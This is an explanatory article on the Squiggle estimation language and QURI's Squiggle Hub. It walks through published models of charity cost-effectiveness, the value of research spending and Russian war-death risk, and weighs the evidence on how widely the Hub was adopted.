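Language models also weaken the argument about short code, because an author hardly cares whether a program takes one line or 15 if Claude writes it. A LessWrong user who tried Squiggle AI liked it better than plain Squiggle, but had got interactive charts faster and with less frustration by asking Claude directly. Gooen agreed that Claude and ChatGPT were hard to beat at many things. He saw Squiggle AI as a tool for fairly specific uses, mainly cost-effectiveness models without much complicated logic. In June 2026 he wrote that more powerful language models were "changing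 the trade-offs around decision tools".

The case for readable code is stronger. As QURI pointed out when it released Squiggle AI, people who write a model themselves already understand it. Someone who asks a question and receives 200 lines of code a minute later has to work out the assumptions, and a compact program with a note beside each number makes that easier. How much this helps depends on whether people open the models and read them.

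## What have researchers published, and did sharing take hold?

The best-documented Squiggle models are older than the Hub, and most are outside it, in Observable notebooks, code repositories or playground links in forum posts. People have written much less about the Hub's public models.

### Charity estimates on Observable

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes its cost-effectiveness analyses as spreadsheets of single-number estimates. *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Nolan, 2022) rebuilds one of them in Squiggle. It covers GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households and that GiveWell uses as a benchmark for other charities. The analysis estimates how much GiveDirectly must spend to double one person's consumption for a year, from a baseline of about $286. Nolan kept nearly all of GiveWell's structure and added ranges to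 the inputs. The ranges came from formal statistical updating where there was enough evidence, and the rest were guesses made with help from the forecaster Nuño Sempere.

The mean cost came to $469, with a 95% interval from $131 to $1,185. Nolan considered this ninefold range fairly narrow for a charity.

The rebuilding also exposed an inconsistency. GiveWell's spreadsheet valued every doubling of consumption equally, so two doublings were worth two units. But when GiveWell discounted future benefits, it assumed that extra money matters less as people get richer, and set a parameter called eta to 1.59. With that value, two doublings are worth only 1.66 units. GiveDirectly's transfers usually raise consumption by less than a doubling, where gains count most, so the correction raises the charity's estimated value. A 20% rise, for example, counts as 0.30 of a doubling instead of 0.26. Using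 1.59 throughout cut the mean cost by about 11%, to $416.

Commenters questioned the correction. One pointed out that the evidence Nolan linked for eta came from the United Kingdom, while GiveDirectly's recipients live in much poorer countries such as Malawi and Uganda. Nolan agreed that eta could be different and that the model should have given it a range. Another comment showed that GiveWell had already addressed a separate point about baseline consumption, and Nolan promised to remove that adjustment. QURI hoped public models would make roughly this kind of exchange possible, although a well-explained spreadsheet might have done the same. Nolan conceded that Guesstimate or Causal could have handled the whole analysis.

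A researcher from the Happier Lives Institute, which also evaluates charities, asked what the ranges meant in practice. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao offered an answer in *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2022), an entry for a GiveWell contest. They spent about 300 hours converting GiveWell's analyses of five top charities and used the ranges to work out how much GiveWell should pay for further research.

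A donor who does no research gives to the charity with the highest expected value per dollar, U. A donor who could learn every charity's true value would always pick the best one and get a higher average value per dollar, I. Squiggle estimates I by drawing one value for each charity, keeping the largest, and averaging the results over many draws. Spending C of a budget M on research is worthwhile as long as I × (M − C) is at least U × M, so the donor can spend up to a share 1 − U/I of the budget on it.

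For the five charities, the limit on research spending was 11.3% of the budget. Based on the published figures, perfect information would raise the value of a dollar from about 0.061 to 0.069 units, where one unit is a year of doubled consumption or its equivalent. Real research never removes all uncertainty, so Nolan and colleagues suggested spending about a tenth of the limit, or 1.1% of the budget.

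They also looked at the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, which treats and helps prevent a severe childbirth injury. Rokebrand's rough three-day analysis gave it an expected value of 0.057, slightly below the leading charity's, so a donor comparing only averages would pass it over. But the estimate was so uncertain that the foundation might well have been the better choice, and the limit for research on it alone was 17%. The number of midwives the foundation trained each year was among the most useful things to find out.

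These percentages depend heavily on how wide the ranges are, and many of the ranges were guesses. The team also admitted to an "aesthetic bias". When a result had very long tails or a large chance of being negative, they assumed they had made a mistake and changed the model. Research is most valuable when a charity might turn out far better or worse than expected, so this habit probably lowered their estimate of research's value. None of the models allowed for the possibility that its structure was wrong.

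GiveWell's own approach is simpler. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explained that GiveWell preferred to adjust individual inputs because people have better intuitions about those than about a final cost-effectiveness figure. It planned to add 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs, which a spreadsheet can hold in two extra columns, and to test more routinely how much the results depend on those inputs.

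### Code repositories and the problem of speed

QURI's *Squiggle models*, on GitHub, collects examples and experiments by the team and others. Its to-do list includes adding different growth scenarios to a model of the money available to effective altruism, along with a range for the chance of gaining another billionaire donor. QURI also planned to add animals to a "toy world" and to include estimates on criminal justice reform.

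One item on the list is an "exponentiation bug" in the money model, which should have drawn the rate of return separately for each year. Suppose an investment's yearly growth factor is `0.95 to 1.15`. If the software draws one value and raises it to the tenth power, the money after ten years is between 0.6 and 4.0 times its starting value. If it draws a new value each year, good and bad years partly cancel out, and the range narrows to about 1.15 to 2.1. Either version may be reasonable, depending on whether the author is unsure about the long-run average or about yearly fluctuations, but the code for the two can look almost the same.

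Dan Wahl ran into a similar problem while converting an estimate from Causal to Squiggle for a $1,000 competition that QURI ran in August 2022. The estimate, for Malawi, came from the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity that works against lead paint. In his first ten hours with Squiggle, Wahl found that two ways of writing the same yearly return gave different results when compounded. He suspected that Squiggle drew new samples for one each time it appeared and reused the same samples for the other.

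Wahl's main complaint was speed. In version 0.3.0, one intermediate result took well over a minute, and the final one, the cost of saving a year of healthy life, never appeared. He could not fully check his conversion against the original, so he published it as unverified. The playground also ran the code as soon as he opened it, which locked up the browser tab.

QURI responded quickly. Version 0.3.1 cut the time for the intermediate result to about five seconds, although the final result still took two minutes. Later improvements brought the original code down to about seven seconds, close to the five that Causal needed for the whole model. QURI also suggested replacing a function Wahl had written with a built-in one. This reduced the time to three seconds but changed the calculation slightly, because the built-in function discarded values outside the permitted range, whereas Wahl's moved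 them to the nearest end of the range.

The speed problem was real, but QURI had largely solved it for this model before the Hub existed. Wahl had also asked for a way to import existing code, which QURI took another year to add.

### Public models on the Hub

A group called "aim" has a public model about clinics on the Hub. The group may belong to AIM (Ambitious Impact), which helps people start charities, although AIM does not seem to have confirmed this anywhere. The subject fits AIM's work, since its *Introducing our newest recommended ideas* lists mobile contraception clinics as one of four ideas recommended for its September 2026 training programme, after research in the second half of 2025.

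Charity Entrepreneurship's published summary, *Expanding access to contraception through mobile clinics*, refers to "our modeling" without naming the software. It estimates that one clinic could serve nearly 10,000 clients a year and provide about 8,800 years of contraceptive use. A charity with 25 clinics would provide 220,000 years at $7.40 each, about $1.6 million in total, and prevent roughly 66,000 unintended pregnancies at about $25 each.

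These are all single figures. Someone thinking of founding such a charity would want to know how much the cost could rise if fewer clients came or more chose short-acting methods. With ten clinics instead of 25, the cost given in the summary is $9.80 per year of protection, a third higher. A Squiggle model could give ranges for all these inputs and let the founder replace them with figures for a particular country.

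OscarD's `saving-for-galaxies` is part of a much more speculative discussion among longtermists. Some think wealth might buy control of distant galaxies after AI has transformed the economy, so a donor might do more good by investing now than by paying for AI safety work. This would work only if today's property rights survived the arrival of superintelligent AI and money could buy control of galaxies. Critics answer that AI safety is the better use of money today, even if a donor could increase their share of the world's wealth a hundredfold in the meantime.

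Nobody has data on these questions. GiveWell can check a household consumption figure against a survey, but the chance that property rights survive is a personal judgement. Publishing the code at least lets people see which judgement they disagree about.

### Reading one model step by step

ElZorro, another user, published a short estimate of the chance that a Russian man of fighting age dies in the war in Ukraine. It gets there by two routes, and the first can be written in one line:

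```squiggle
(0.05 to 0.30) * (0.05 to 0.30)
```

A calculation like this multiplies the chance of a first step, such as being sent to the front, by the chance of dying after it. Each input has a median of about 12%, and their product has a median of 1.5%, with a 90% interval from about 0.4% to 5%. The second method starts from the total number of deaths and gives about 1%.

Readers can check the second route against outside evidence. *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona with Meduza, estimates how many male Russian citizens aged 18 to 59 had been killed by the end of 2025. Journalists counted inheritance cases in a public register and used a separate list of named dead to work out how many deaths each case represents. The total is about 0.9% of the roughly 40 million Russian men in this age group, which supports ElZorro's figure of 1%, at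 least for deaths up to that date.

The same count helps with the first route. A 5% chance would mean about two million deaths, nearly six times Mediazona's estimate. The bottom of the interval, 0.4%, would mean about 170,000, half the number who had already died. If the question is about the average man, a reader can therefore rule out the lowest values and ask what would have to happen for the highest to be correct.

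Readers can also challenge the inputs. If the first input is the chance of being sent to the front, its median of 12% implies that nearly five million men were sent. A reader who thinks two million have fought would put it at 5%. With 352,000 deaths, those men would have had an 18% chance of dying, which is still within ElZorro's range for the second input, so this reader would dispute only the first.

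The multiplication also treats the inputs as independent. If Russia sent more men, each might face less danger, so one input would fall as the other rose and the true interval would be narrower. If a more intense war raised both inputs, the interval would be wider, at most 0.25% to 9%.

The first route gives a single probability of 2%, the mean of the product, twice the second route's answer. Readers of a forum comment that gave the chance as "1 or 2 per cent" would see none of this.

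Even a perfect average would be a poor guide to an individual man's risk, because a prisoner recruited into an assault unit and an office worker in Moscow face very different risks. The age limits and the end date also matter, since a longer war will kill more people.

Mediazona's count is also uncertain. It includes about 90,000 deaths that courts declared or officials registered at least 180 days late, and the estimate for these runs only to mid-2025. A cautious reading of the court claims gives about 62,000 instead. Using the lower number would reduce the total by 8%, a small change compared with the range from the first route, whose low and high ends differ by a factor of 12.

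### Can other people follow the code?

ElZorro's calculation is easy to follow because it is short. In early 2023, a tutorial on the EA Forum recommended Squiggle for models that take up to about ten hours to build, if the author was comfortable with code and didn't expect to share the model widely. It recommended Guesstimate or Causal for wider sharing, since their readers don't have to read code. QURI launched the Hub, its platform for sharing Squiggle models, six months later.

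The tutorial also suggested remedies: choosing clear variable names, writing plenty of comments, and ending the program with the result the author wants people to see. The Hub supports all of these, but they take extra work, and someone making a quick estimate for their own use has little reason to do it.

QURI largely accepted the criticism. *Introducing Squiggle AI*, published in January 2025, described the problem as a "significant challenge" even after much work on the playground and a style guide. Many viewers can't program, and small changes in a definition can greatly change a result, so each variable needs a careful explanation. Results may also have several dimensions, which are best shown in charts designed for the model. Squiggle's fixed set of charts limits how well an author can show them.

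### How many people use it?

In *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle*, Sempere (2022) hoped his examples would lead to more estimates, wider use of the language and "ultimately better decisions". There is some evidence on the first two outcomes and very little on the third.

QURI does not appear to have published how many models or users the Hub has, or how often people import each other's work. At the Hub's launch, QURI had made several small models and a few friends had added others. The only user count it seems to have released is for Squiggle AI, which 30 outsiders tried before its launch. One user said they were estimating the effects of Islamic charitable giving, and another said they had used Squiggle at the forecasting company FutureSearch when spreadsheets were inadequate.

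The first five models on a copy of the Hub's front page from 17 May 2026 were last updated between 30 March and 8 May, so people were still editing public models a few weeks before QURI went into maintenance mode. If the page puts the newest changes first, only five public models had changed in the previous seven weeks. But the list leaves out private models, including unpublished Squiggle AI results. It also doesn't show how many people read a model without changing it, so a popular estimate that needs no corrections would look abandoned.

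The EA Forum lists 34 posts about Squiggle from March 2022 to February 2025, on topics as varied as nuclear risk, the number of future effective altruist billionaires and the market value of OpenAI. Twenty-six appeared before the Hub opened and one announced it. Only seven came afterwards, and Gooen wrote three of those. The others were a model of the cost of leaving an organisation, an impact evaluation by the health-training charity HealthLearn, and two posts by the user niplav, one about an AI race with China and one about fixing security flaws in open-source software.

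The drop suggests that the Hub did not lead to a new increase in public discussion, but use of Squiggle may not have fallen. Forum users add the tags by hand and can easily miss a post that links to a model in a footnote. QURI's competition, GiveWell's contest and QURI's own announcements also raised the early total. Once the Hub existed, people could publish a model without writing a post about it.

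Evidence that a model changed a decision is harder to find. When QURI released Squiggle in 2022, it reported that the Future Fund had begun using the language experimentally to estimate the value of grants, but the fund soon closed. Nolan, who had worked extensively on GiveWell's figures, doubted that adding upper and lower estimates for its top charities would affect any decisions. In June 2026 Gooen wrote that "impactful researchers" still used Guesstimate and Squiggle, but he did not name them or describe a decision that a model on the Hub had changed.
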